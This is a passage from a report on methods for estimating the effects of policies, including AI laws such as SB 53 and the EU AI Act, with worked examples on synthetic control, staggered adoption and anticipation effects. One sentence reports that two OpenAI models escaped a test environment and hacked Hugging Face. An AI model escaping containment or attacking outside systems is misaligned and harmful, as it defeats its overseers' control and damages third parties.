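| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

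The sign can change this way if states with laws had more AI content all along, but AI content rose more slowly there once the laws began. The two regressions also differ in which candidates they include, how they scale the score and how they date the laws, so the state effects may not explain the whole reversal.

Gueorguieva and colleagues call the overall difference "essentially zero", but the interval is too wide to support that. Relative to an average score of around 0.06, the interval includes both a very large reduction and a substantial increase, so the study can't show whether the laws had no effect or a big one.

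The federal estimate's interval excludes zero, but it is one of 12 estimates in the table, which covers three outcomes for each of four groups. If the laws had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. The estimates also don't show that the laws affected federal candidates and not state ones, because the federal and state estimates differ by only 0.009, far less than the margin of error on either.

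The federal estimate rests on thin data. Of the 956 federal candidates the study lists, 938 ran in 2024, so very few can have run in the same state before and after a law took effect. State races have a similar problem, because 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024, compared with only four in 2023 and two in 2025. Fourteen states changed status during the study, and in most of them the comparison must rely heavily on special elections, which fill vacant seats, or on a few races for other offices.

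The size of the federal estimate is another reason for doubt. If candidates under a law scored about 0.062, the estimate implies they would have scored 0.097 without it, a cut in AI content of more than a third. That is a large effect for laws that mostly don't restrict ordinary AI use. Nearly all of them target "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake recording of an opponent, and many apply only in the last few months before an election. Using a chatbot to write a biography for a campaign website raises a candidate's score but breaks none of these laws.

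The laws could therefore have worked without changing the score. If they stopped every fake recording while candidates kept using chatbots for routine writing, Gueorguieva and colleagues would have found almost no effect, especially as they didn't analyze video. Or nervous campaigns may also have given up harmless uses of AI, which would lower the score without showing that deception had fallen. An evaluator would need to count deceptive content separately, which would probably require reading and watching much of the content.

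The researchers warn that the differences "are not evidence that the laws caused candidates to change their behavior". They offer the figures as a baseline for studying later elections, which is a reasonable use. They report no check on whether states with and without laws were following similar trends before the laws. Such a check would have been weak, because there were so few elections before most of the laws.

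### When laws start at different times

States adopted the election laws in different years, which creates a problem that the Italian ban did not. Economists long used the standard regression in such cases with little concern. In 2021 Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that its estimate is a weighted average of many two-group comparisons, some of which use places that already have the law as the comparison group. If the law's effect grows over time, those comparisons are biased.

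Suppose two states would each have 20 deceptive campaign ads a year without a law. Each state's law prevents 2 ads in its first year and 10 in its second.

| Deceptive ads | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (law from year 2) | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| State B (law from year 3) | 20 | 20 | 18 |

The laws reduced deceptive ads every year they were in force, by an average of 4.7. Yet the standard regression estimates that they increased them by 2. It gets there by averaging two comparisons:

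State A against State B, years 1 to 2: (18 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −2

State B against State A, years 2 to 3: (18 − 20) − (10 − 18) = +6

The result of −2 is correct because State B had no law yet, so it shows what would have happened in State A without one. The +6 is wrong because State A's law was still becoming more effective in year 3, and the regression uses State A's fall of 8 ads as the normal trend. Compared with that trend, State B's law appears to have added 6 ads, even though ads there fell by 2. If each law had prevented the same number of ads every year, both comparisons would have given the right answer.

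Including states with no law reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If a State C has no law and stays at 20 ads throughout, the standard regression estimates an effect of −2, which has the right sign but is less than half the size of the true average.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a remedy in 2021. They estimate the effect separately for each group of places that adopted a law at the same time, and for each period afterwards, using only places without the law for comparison. Then they average the results. With State C, their method gives the correct effects of −2 and −10 for State A and −2 for State B, and therefore the correct average. Without State C, it gives only the −2 for State A in year 2, because by year 3 no state is left without the law. Bonabi and colleagues cite this work as a reason for studying the Italian ban, which cut everyone off at once.

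Gueorguieva and colleagues don't report a correction of this kind, although the laws in their data began at different times. The laws' effects could easily have changed as they aged. Candidates might take a law more seriously after the first prosecution, or less seriously once they notice that nobody enforces it. About half the states had no such law, so researchers could remove the faulty comparisons by comparing states that adopted a law only with states that never had one. This couldn't make up for the lack of elections before most of the laws began.

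## Can one country or a handful of companies support an estimate?

The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban followed tens of thousands of programmers, but only one country had a ban. Evaluators of AI rules will often face this problem. When one state passes a law or a few large companies sign a pledge, collecting more data about them doesn't add another state or company. Economists have methods designed for such cases. Five teams severely tested the best known, synthetic control, when they used it to estimate what a lockdown would have done in Sweden.

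### Building a comparison from several places

Difference-in-differences usually gives every comparison unit the same weight. In synthetic control, a researcher weights untreated units so that their average closely resembles the treated unit before the intervention. Abadie, who helped invent the method, explains it in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021).

The researcher first chooses a donor pool, the set of untreated units that could plausibly contribute to the comparison. Units that adopted a similar rule, or that felt the effects of this one, don't belong in it. The researcher then gives each donor a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. Within those limits, a computer searches for the weights that bring the average as close as possible to the treated unit before the intervention, on the outcome and on other characteristics that help to predict it. Applying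 the same weights to the donors' later outcomes gives an estimate of the counterfactual. With J donors, numbered 2 to J + 1, the estimated effect at time t is:

Y_1,t − (w_2 × Y_2,t + w_3 × Y_3,t + … + w_J+1 × Y_J+1,t)

Y_1,t is the treated unit's outcome, and each w is a donor's weight. In this invented example, a law applies to one developer from year 3, and the outcome is the number of safety items the developer discloses.

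| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated developer | 50 | 54 | 70 | |
| Donor A | 40 | 42 | 44 | 0.5 |
| Donor B | 60 | 66 | 72 | 0.5 |
| Donor C | 20 | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 50 | 54 | 58 | |

The average of A's and B's disclosures matches the regulated developer's in both earlier years. In year 3 that average is 58 items and the regulated developer discloses 70, so the estimated effect is 12 items. Difference-in-differences with all three donors would give about 5, because C's disclosures were growing much faster than the regulated developer's.

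Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on West German incomes. Income per person in the 1980s averaged 15,809 dollars in West Germany and 13,669 in the 16 donor countries. A mix of Austria (42 percent), the United States (22), Japan (16), Switzerland (11) and the Netherlands (9) averaged 15,802. This mix followed West Germany closely from 1960 to 1990, and West Germany fell behind it after reunification.

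The thirty-year match matters because of traits that nobody has measured. In simplified form, the method assumes that:

outcome without the intervention = common trend + λ_t × μ_j + noise

Here μ_j is a hidden trait of unit j, and λ_t is how much that trait matters at time t. Difference-in-differences can account for a hidden trait only if its importance stays constant. Synthetic control allows the importance to change, because a mix of donors that tracks the treated unit through many such changes probably shares the trait. Over a short period, though, the weights may just reproduce noise (overfitting), and adding donors makes this more likely. The exact match in the invented example is therefore very weak evidence that the mix shares the trait, since three donors can often reproduce two years of figures by chance.

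### The lowest possible p-value

With a single treated unit, researchers can't directly tell how far off the estimate might be. Abadie and his colleagues use placebo tests to address this. The researcher pretends that the law applied to one donor, builds a synthetic version of that donor from the others, and records the gap between the two after the law's start date. Repeating this for every donor shows what gaps arise where there was no law.

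Some donors have no good match even before the law, and these would show a large gap afterward in any case. The researcher therefore usually divides the typical gap after the law by the typical gap before it, and ranks all the units by this ratio:

p = number of units with a ratio at least as large as the treated unit's ÷ (J + 1)

The count includes the treated unit, so p can never be lower than 1/(J + 1), where J is the number of untreated units. With nine untreated developers, the lowest possible value is 0.10, however large the law's effect on the regulated company. Reaching 0.05 takes at least nineteen untreated developers, and going below it takes at least twenty. More years of data or better measurements would make the ranking more trustworthy but would not lower this limit.

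The p-value is the probability of getting such a result by chance only if every unit was equally likely to get the law. Governments don't adopt policies at random, and for some events random assignment makes no sense. Abadie's example is German reunification, since France had no country to reunify with. In most applications, the p-value is better understood as a measure of how unusual the treated unit looks compared with the donors.

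### Five versions of a Swedish lockdown

In the spring of 2020, Sweden mostly advised its citizens to keep their distance, while nearly all its neighbors locked down. The studies reverse the usual arrangement by making Sweden the "treated" country because it had no lockdown. The donor countries did lock down, so synthetic Sweden estimates what would have happened in Sweden with a lockdown. Because Swedes were already going out less by choice, the studies compare lockdown orders with advice and voluntary caution.

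*The lockdown effect* (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2021) matched infections in one version of its analysis and deaths in another. *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* (Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo, 2022) used eight indicators, because Sweden tested so few people early on that its case counts were unreliable. *The unseen toll* (Ege, Mellace and Menon, 2023) used excess deaths from all causes. *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* (Herby, 2026) compares these three studies and two others, one by Sang-Wook Cho (2020) and one by Martin Conyon and Steen Thomsen (2021).

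| Study | Period used for matching | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | 25 days | About 75% fewer infections with a lockdown; excess mortality 25 percentage points lower | 0.097 |
| Conyon and Thomsen | 24 days | Deaths 160–200% higher without a lockdown | Not computed |
| Born and colleagues | 13 days | 75% fewer infections and 38% fewer Covid deaths with a lockdown | Not computed |
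| Latour and colleagues | 15 days | 61% fewer infections by May 17 and 40% fewer Covid deaths with a lockdown | Not computed |
| Ege and colleagues | 20 weeks | About 3,420 to 4,411 fewer deaths from all causes with a lockdown | About 0.17 (Herby's calculation) |

The three studies without a p-value had 11, 13 and 15 donors. The lowest p-values they could have produced were 0.083, 0.071 and 0.063, so none could have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. Cho had 30 donors, and 0.097 is what Sweden would get for ranking third out of 31. According to Herby, Cho's estimate for infections became significant only after day 100, in mid-June. Recorded cases in Sweden were rising at that point while deaths and intensive-care admissions were falling, which suggests that more testing may explain some of the gap.

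The p-value of 0.17 is in dispute. Ege and colleagues ran the placebo tests but reported no p-value, and concluded from a graph that the Swedish result was unlikely to be chance. Herby counted on the same graph at least four of the 29 donors with a gap as large as Sweden's by the end of September, which gives 5/30 when Sweden is included. Part of the disagreement is about timing, because Ege and colleagues emphasize the peak in late June, when the running total of extra deaths reached 4,411. Their figure of 3,420 is the average of that running total over the period.

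Herby is right that a peak is a poor choice, because looking for the largest gap exaggerates chance differences. But his count doesn't appear to allow for donors that matched badly before the lockdowns. If all four were bad matches and a researcher dropped them, p would fall to 1/26, or about 0.04. Ege and colleagues also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which combines the two methods, and estimated about 3,100 avoidable deaths, with an interval from roughly 500 to 5,700. The interval excludes zero, but its upper end is more than ten times its lower end.

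### Thirteen days of data

Thirteen days of data is very little for choosing weights on 13 countries, although Born and colleagues argue that infections multiply so quickly that this is long enough to reveal how exposed a country was. When matched on infections, synthetic Sweden was mostly Denmark, the Netherlands, Finland and Norway. When matched on deaths, it was 57.5 percent Belgium, with most of the rest from Portugal and Finland. Only Finland had a substantial weight both times. Across all versions of the analysis, the estimated reduction in deaths ranged from 26 to 82 percent.

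Even the date of a lockdown is uncertain by several days. Denmark closed its libraries and leisure facilities by March 13, its schools by March 16, and its bars and restaurants by March 18. The matching period is about two weeks, so the choice among these dates could noticeably change the result.

Ege and colleagues avoided the short window by matching on excess deaths from November 2019, and they got a close fit. But most of those 20 weeks came before the virus was spreading widely in Europe. The hidden trait that mattered most in March was how many people already had the virus, and this had almost no influence on deaths in December, so λ_t in the notation above was close to zero for most of the matching period. Two countries with the same excess deaths over the winter could therefore have had very different numbers of infections by the end of February.

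### The same policy in four parts of Sweden

Herby tested for this problem using school holidays. Swedish regions take their winter break in different weeks, from week 7 to week 10. Skiers who went to the Alps in week 9, when the Stockholm area has its break, brought home far more of the virus than those who traveled earlier or later. Herby divided Sweden into four imaginary countries by holiday week and built a synthetic control for each from 30 countries, matching on data back to 2016. None of the four had a lockdown, so differences between the estimates can't be due to differences in policy.

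Only the week 9 regions showed a notable effect, and it was not statistically significant. The estimates for the other three were much smaller and were negative by the end of the summer, which would mean that a lockdown increased deaths. Herby concludes that the method's estimates reflected how much virus had arrived before the lockdowns.

Herby's test is good evidence that the national estimates depend heavily on Stockholm, but weaker evidence that a lockdown would have done nothing there. He expected a real effect to be about the same size in all four areas, but a lockdown that prevents 40 percent of deaths will save many more people where the virus is already widespread. He accepts that his results don't rule out a benefit in the Stockholm region. Belgium offers some support for his explanation, since it also had its holiday in week 9 and, despite locking down, had one of Europe's highest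 death rates that spring. But the version of synthetic Sweden that was more than half Belgian still implied 38 percent fewer deaths with a lockdown.

Herby also objects that some effects appeared too soon. Few people who died of Covid died within two weeks of infection, yet Ege and colleagues found a gap opening at the end of March, as soon as their hypothetical lockdown began. The objection is fair but somewhat overstated, because most of the countries in their synthetic Sweden had locked down a week or two earlier. It applies less to Latour and colleagues, who found effects within a week but allowed for an 18-day delay when they studied deaths.

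Researchers' choice of places to study may have biased the wider literature too. Herby lists 12 synthetic control analyses of lockdowns, and nine of them cover Sweden, Italy or New York, which all had many deaths in the first wave. A place with unusually many deaths will tend to do worse than a weighted average of other places, whatever its policy.

Herby co-wrote the meta-analysis that found only small benefits from lockdowns, so he has a stake in this dispute. Econ Journal Watch (2026), which published his critique, invited the researchers he criticized to reply, but its page for the article listed no reply in April 2026. The short matching periods and the missing or weak p-values are good reasons not to rely on the size of any of the five estimates. These weaknesses do not establish whether a Swedish lockdown would have saved lives.

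### Why ordinary standard errors fail

An evaluator could skip the placebo tests and run a regression, which will often report a small standard error. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, explain why this is misleading, using a simple comparison of two averages. The uncertainty in the estimate comes from both groups:

variance of the estimate = σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀

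N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated units, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of their outcomes. With one treated unit, the first term equals σ₁² and usually accounts for most of the uncertainty. The standard formula estimates σ₁² from how far the treated units' outcomes are from their average. A single unit's outcome is its own average, so the formula estimates the first term as zero. This leaves only the second term, which shrinks as the evaluator adds untreated units.

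Alvarez and colleagues simulated data with 100 untreated units and no effect. A test at the 5 percent level should wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time. With one treated unit, the test did so 84 percent of the time; with two, 35 percent; and with five, 15 percent.

Researchers often cluster their standard errors by state or company because people in the same state are not independent observations, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that with one treated cluster, the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. Having very few untreated clusters is just as bad. The earlier comparison of seven companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice with two that didn't would therefore fail, even though most of the companies were treated.

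Conley and Taber's 2011 remedy is to estimate the treated unit's random variation from that of the untreated units. Suppose a regulated developer adds 20 disclosures while 40 unregulated developers add an average of 10. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect is then 10. If 6 of the 40 had changes at least 10 disclosures above or below that average, gaps this large are fairly common without a law, and the p-value is 6/40, or 0.15.

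The method needs many untreated units, and it assumes that the treated unit's random changes follow the same distribution as theirs. Roth and colleagues suggest the method may be reasonable with 3 treated states and 47 untreated ones, but they call the assumption strong. Figures usually fluctuate more in small states than in large ones, so the test finds too many effects when the treated state is small and too few when it is large. Later researchers corrected for this by estimating how the fluctuations depend on size, which also requires many untreated units.

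Randomization inference relies instead on knowing how units were chosen for treatment. If an agency drew lots to inspect 3 of 12 developers, it could have drawn any of 220 groups. An evaluator can calculate the difference in outcomes between each possible group and the remaining developers. The p-value is the share of these differences at least as large as the one for the group actually drawn, so it can be as low as 1/220. The developers don't have to be similar, but the evaluator has to know each group's chance of being drawn. Nobody knows those chances when companies choose for themselves whether to sign a pledge.

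### What is left for AI

Data on frontier developers meet almost none of these methods' requirements. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies. If a law covered one of them and all the others were suitable comparisons, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/13, or about 0.08. Only two editions of the index came out before Newsom signed SB 53, and the researchers changed their method between them. The outcomes also jump with each model release. With swings as large as Meta's 29-point fall, an evaluator could not detect a 10-point rise in disclosure caused by a law.

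Company size causes another difficulty. SB 53 requires a safety framework from frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The frontier developers it exempts from this requirement all earn less, so no weighted average of them can match a regulated developer's revenue. Abadie suggests comparing changes or growth rates instead, but this can increase the noise, and large and small companies might have grown at different rates anyway.

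An estimate is more feasible for questions about countries, because there are more of them and they have longer records. Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, compared 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT at its launch with 27 where it did not. Their GitHub data covered 11 quarters before the launch and two from the launch onward.

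| Outcome per 100,000 people | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | +899* | +595 | +646* |
| Software projects | 1,098 | +1,657* | +465 | +205 |
| Developer accounts | 527 | +579* | +14 | +52 |

*Statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

The difference-in-differences estimate for developer accounts is larger than the baseline average. ChatGPT can hardly have had so large an effect by March 2023, four months after its release. More likely, countries with access were already gaining developers faster, which synthetic control is designed to correct for. Quispe and Grijalba conclude that ChatGPT increased all three outcomes, but the evidence is reasonable only for code uploads. Synthetic control doesn't rule out effects on the other two, however, because its standard error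 for developer accounts is 204.

Release dates could also support an estimate if the unit is a country. For each major model, an evaluator could record how many days after its first launch it reached users in each of several dozen countries, then see whether the delay grew in a place that adopted a rule. A delay of several months should stand out, but one of a few days probably would not. The European Union's 27 members would count as one treated unit because the same law took effect in all of them. The comparison would also need enough releases before the rule, and comparison countries where the rule didn't change companies' launch plans.

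New York's Local Law 144 meets some of the requirements, since many other large American cities have long employment records. But employers have posted so few audits that any citywide effect would probably be too small to detect.

Synthetic control can't estimate a policy's effect on a catastrophe that has never happened, because the treated unit and every donor have records of all zeros, so any set of weights gives a perfect match.

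## What if companies respond before a rule applies, or outside its territory?

Evaluators of AI laws can seldom find a period before the law had any effect, or a group of companies it never affected, to use as a comparison. Companies can read a bill years before it applies to them and may change their practices early, and many find it easier to adopt one policy worldwide than a different one in each country. These anticipation effects and spillovers can make a law that worked look ineffective.

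### A baseline taken too late

In the invented example of safety disclosures, regulated developers rose from 40 items to 60, and unregulated developers from 25 to 35. Suppose developers began preparing as soon as the government announced the law. By the day before it took effect, regulated developers had reached 55 items and unregulated developers 30.

| When the evaluator takes the baseline | Regulated | Unregulated | Estimated effect |
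|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 40 | 25 | (60 − 40) − (35 − 25) = 10 |
| The day before the law applies | 55 | 30 | (60 − 55) − (35 − 30) = 0 |

Without the law, the regulated developers would have gained 5 items by that day, like everyone else, and reached 45. The law had already added the other 10 of their 55 items, and the late baseline subtracts those 10 from the estimated effect.

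Researchers usually deal with early responses by assuming "no anticipation". In *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out that the standard formula, taken literally, only rules out a policy changing the past, which is impossible anyway. Researchers are actually concerned that the decision to adopt a policy, which comes before the policy takes effect, can change behavior by itself. In Pennsylvania, for example, insurers seem to have changed their premiums before the federal government approved the state's expansion of Medicaid.

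Piccininni and colleagues therefore treat the decision and its implementation as separate causes. In the invented example, an estimate of 0 could be correct if the question is only what the law's start added once everyone knew it was coming. That holds only if developers would still have reached 60 had the government canceled the law at the last moment. If they would have slipped back to 50, the law's start added 10 items and the estimate of 0 is wrong. Most people who ask whether a law worked want to know the effect of the decision, so the baseline should come before the announcement.

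### One policy for every market

Spillover distorts the other half of the calculation. Suppose 6 of the 10 items that unregulated developers added came from adopting the policy that the law requires elsewhere. Without the law they would have added only 4, and the regulated developers would have gone from 40 to 44. The true effect on the regulated developers is 16 items, but the estimate is still 10, because the method subtracts the effect on the comparison group:

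16 − 6 = 10

An evaluator who doesn't know how much of the comparison group's rise came from the law can still put bounds on the law's effect. The law may have caused none of those 10 items or all of them, so its effect on the regulated developers is between 10 and 20 items. This assumes that the law didn't reduce disclosure anywhere and that disclosure wouldn't have fallen without it.

Companies often follow European rules in places where they don't have to, which political scientists call the Brussels effect. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, changed privacy policies around the world, and AI developers' policies still use its terms, according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). The same study found little trace of the AI Act. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly, in a supplementary document.

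That is weak evidence against a spillover, since a company can change how it tests models without mentioning the Act in its privacy policy. The same problem arises on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 descriptions of shared material that referred to the Act, but 1,128 of them contained short statements about who was responsible for complying rather than how they complied. Other developers may have complied without naming the Act. The study also covers a single snapshot, up to September 3, 2026, so it can't show whether developers changed anything.

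OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is clearer evidence of overlap. The company uses this one document both as its safety framework under California's SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. Comparing Europe with the United States would therefore show no difference, just as comparing European countries would show no difference in the objection form, which OpenAI gave to all of Europe.

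An evaluator could compare companies by how much they depend on the regulated market. If the AI Act changes behavior, a developer that earns 40 percent of its revenue in Europe should usually respond more than one that earns 5 percent. This comparison misses any response that doesn't depend on European revenue, such as a change that every developer makes because customers come to expect it.

### When did the EU AI Act begin?

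The AI Act has at least half a dozen plausible starting dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, with no separate duties for general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main terms, including duties for those models |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the law, which enters into force on August 1 |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin |
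| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the duties for high-risk systems |
| July 27, 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, 16 months late |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices, a year late |

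The right date depends on the duty and outcome the evaluator is studying. April 2021 is too early for general-purpose models because the proposal didn't yet contain the duties that now apply to them. August 2025 is probably too late because developers had known the main terms for 20 months by then. If developers ignored the duties until the Commission could fine them, the change would appear only around August 2026.

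Some developers seem to have changed what they publish in response to upcoming deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached, but that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. The timing suggests that the companies acted in anticipation of the rules, though it doesn't separate the effect of the European deadline from that of the American ones.

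*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) is one of the few attempts to estimate an effect of the Act. It covers AI-enabled medical devices, because earlier research had suggested that the Act would keep products off the European market. The study uses six years of data to compare regulatory approvals, new patent filings and venture capital funding before and after the Act was announced, with sources including the US Food and Drug Administration, the OECD and the World Intellectual Property Organization.

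The researchers found no lasting, statistically significant change, except that average values in the OECD data differed between EU and non-EU countries. They concluded that the announcement did not significantly change the number of approved devices in the EU. The difference in the OECD averages is weak evidence of an effect, since the two groups may have differed before the Act.

An announcement is a sensible break point for venture capital, because investors can react to news within weeks. It suits approvals less well, because a device that regulators approve a year after the announcement was probably in development long before it. The Act's high-risk duties for medical devices also won't apply until August 2028. The result is some evidence against a sudden early fall in approvals, but it can't show what manufacturers will do when they have to comply.

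The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act. An evaluator who compared European approvals before and after the proposal would have trouble separating its effect from the regulation's.

### Two compliance frameworks in California

SB 53 has a shorter history, but the date it began to affect companies is just as uncertain. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on December 19 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework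 on May 28.

Anthropic wrote its framework before January 1 to comply with SB 53, so it is an anticipation effect. An evaluator who took January 1 as the start and counted compliance frameworks would misclassify it as existing practice. The same evaluator would treat OpenAI's compliance framework from May as an effect of the law, although OpenAI has had a safety framework, its Preparedness Framework, since December 2023.

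In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required for that model and that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute was therefore about whether OpenAI had followed the Preparedness Framework, since the new document didn't exist until months later. An evaluator also can't attribute the new document to California alone, because it came out about two months before the EU could begin enforcing its own requirements.

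The contents of these documents are only partly new. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. Both companies also promise to publish material changes to their frameworks, with justifications, within 30 days. That promise is easier to attribute to SB 53 because it closely follows one of the law's requirements.

### When practice comes before the law

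The state laws on frontier AI mirror industry practice partly because legislators dropped provisions that went further. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. In July 2025 California legislators amended SB 53 to require outside evaluators, then removed the requirement before final passage. After fierce opposition, an outside-evaluator requirement was also dropped from New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025.

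By that month, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of them published theirs in February 2025, after California had vetoed one bill but before it added a safety-framework requirement to the next. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer would comply with SB 53's reporting duty if its technical reports already contained the required information. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

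If companies' good practices led to a law, the correlation between the two will exaggerate the law's effect. The same reverse causality made strict lockdowns look deadly. SB 53's immediate effect on a company like Anthropic may be close to zero.

A law may have a larger effect on companies whose existing practices it did not copy. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during development, a month after two of its own models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had already strengthened its security at "great cost". If California grants the request, the rule may change little at OpenAI but force competitors to build systems they don't have. An average over all regulated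 developers would hide that difference.

Illinois may offer an easier test. Its SB 315 requires outside evaluation, so any developer that had not been using outside evaluators would have to start. A researcher could look for an immediate effect from that requirement, while expecting little from the duties that SB 315 shares with SB 53.

### Would companies have gone backward?

A law that changes nothing at first can still prevent companies' practices from declining later. Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures companies can't quietly abandon their commitments as models become more capable or competition intensifies. In the figures below, a hypothetical law copies existing practice, so regulated developers disclose the same amount throughout.

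| | When the law starts | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated developers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Unregulated developers | 35 | 34 | 25 |
| Estimated effect | | 1 | 10 |

A before-and-after comparison of regulated developers gives an estimated effect of zero every year. Difference-in-differences shows an effect of 10 items after three years, if regulated developers would have cut back as much as the others without the law. An evaluator who stopped after one year would have concluded the law did almost nothing.

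Companies weaken their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Of the changes he traced, 75 percent weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of material changes. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

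The 75 percent probably somewhat overstates the overall weakening, because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it was also strengthened in other ways. A language model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results. Weaker text also doesn't always mean weaker precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. Still, the data make backsliding a realistic counterfactual.

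SB 53 does not forbid weakening a safety framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that a company must follow its own framework but can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. If the law works as Anthropic expects, companies should weaken their frameworks unannounced less often, though they might continue to do so openly.

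To test this, an evaluator could record whether each commitment survives from one version of a company's safety policy to the next, and compare companies above and below SB 53's revenue threshold, before and after the law. The most informative periods would be those when a commitment becomes harder to keep, for example when a competitor releases a stronger model. If commitments survive such periods more often at companies above the threshold than at those below it, and this was not so before the law, that would be evidence that the law helps protect them.

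The data are limited because only seven of Zhu's twelve developers had published more than one labeled version of a framework. Companies also make some promises in documents that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework and a separate voluntary policy, and the pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy. An evaluator has to track each promise across both documents. Otherwise, a company could appear to have kept every promise by moving the riskier ones out of its compliance framework.

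Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework had gone through four versions by July 2026 and that the company had removed the first three from its website. The changelog is still available, but outsiders can't check it unless they saved the earlier versions.

### Moving the start date

The simplest way to account for anticipation is to estimate the effect from several dates, such as a law's announcement, passage, start and first enforcement. If regulated developers begin to differ from the others soon after the announcement, anticipation is a plausible explanation. If the gap was already growing before the announcement, the two groups were probably on different trends. The evaluator should publish every estimate, because reporting only the largest would exaggerate the effect.

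Another remedy is to leave out the period when companies may have been preparing. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) sets out the rule for a policy that starts in period e when nobody responds more than δ periods early:

baseline period = e − δ − 1

For SB 53, e is January 2026. If developers began preparing no more than four months ahead, the baseline is August 2025, the last full month before Anthropic's endorsement and Newsom's signature. But some developers may have been preparing for a California law since Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. δ would then be 23 months and the baseline January 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies with published frameworks. An earlier baseline also leaves more time for other influences to affect developers, in this case the Seoul pledge and its deadline. For the AI Act, a baseline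 before the 2021 proposal would predate ChatGPT by more than a year.

*Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) offers an alternative for cases where nobody knows when preparation began. The evaluator assumes a limit on the size of the early response instead of its length. In the invented example, the baseline from the day before the law gave an estimate of 0. If early preparation had added between 0 and 12 items to the regulated developers' disclosures by then, the true effect would be between 0 and 12. That range includes the correct answer of 10, but also no effect.

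### Using a postponement

A postponement can separate the effect of a deadline from the effects of other changes at the time. Piccininni and colleagues imagine an experiment in which a government blocks a policy after a state has decided to adopt it. The EU did something similar when it moved the start of many duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2027. The amendment took effect only six days before the original deadline, according to the dates in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

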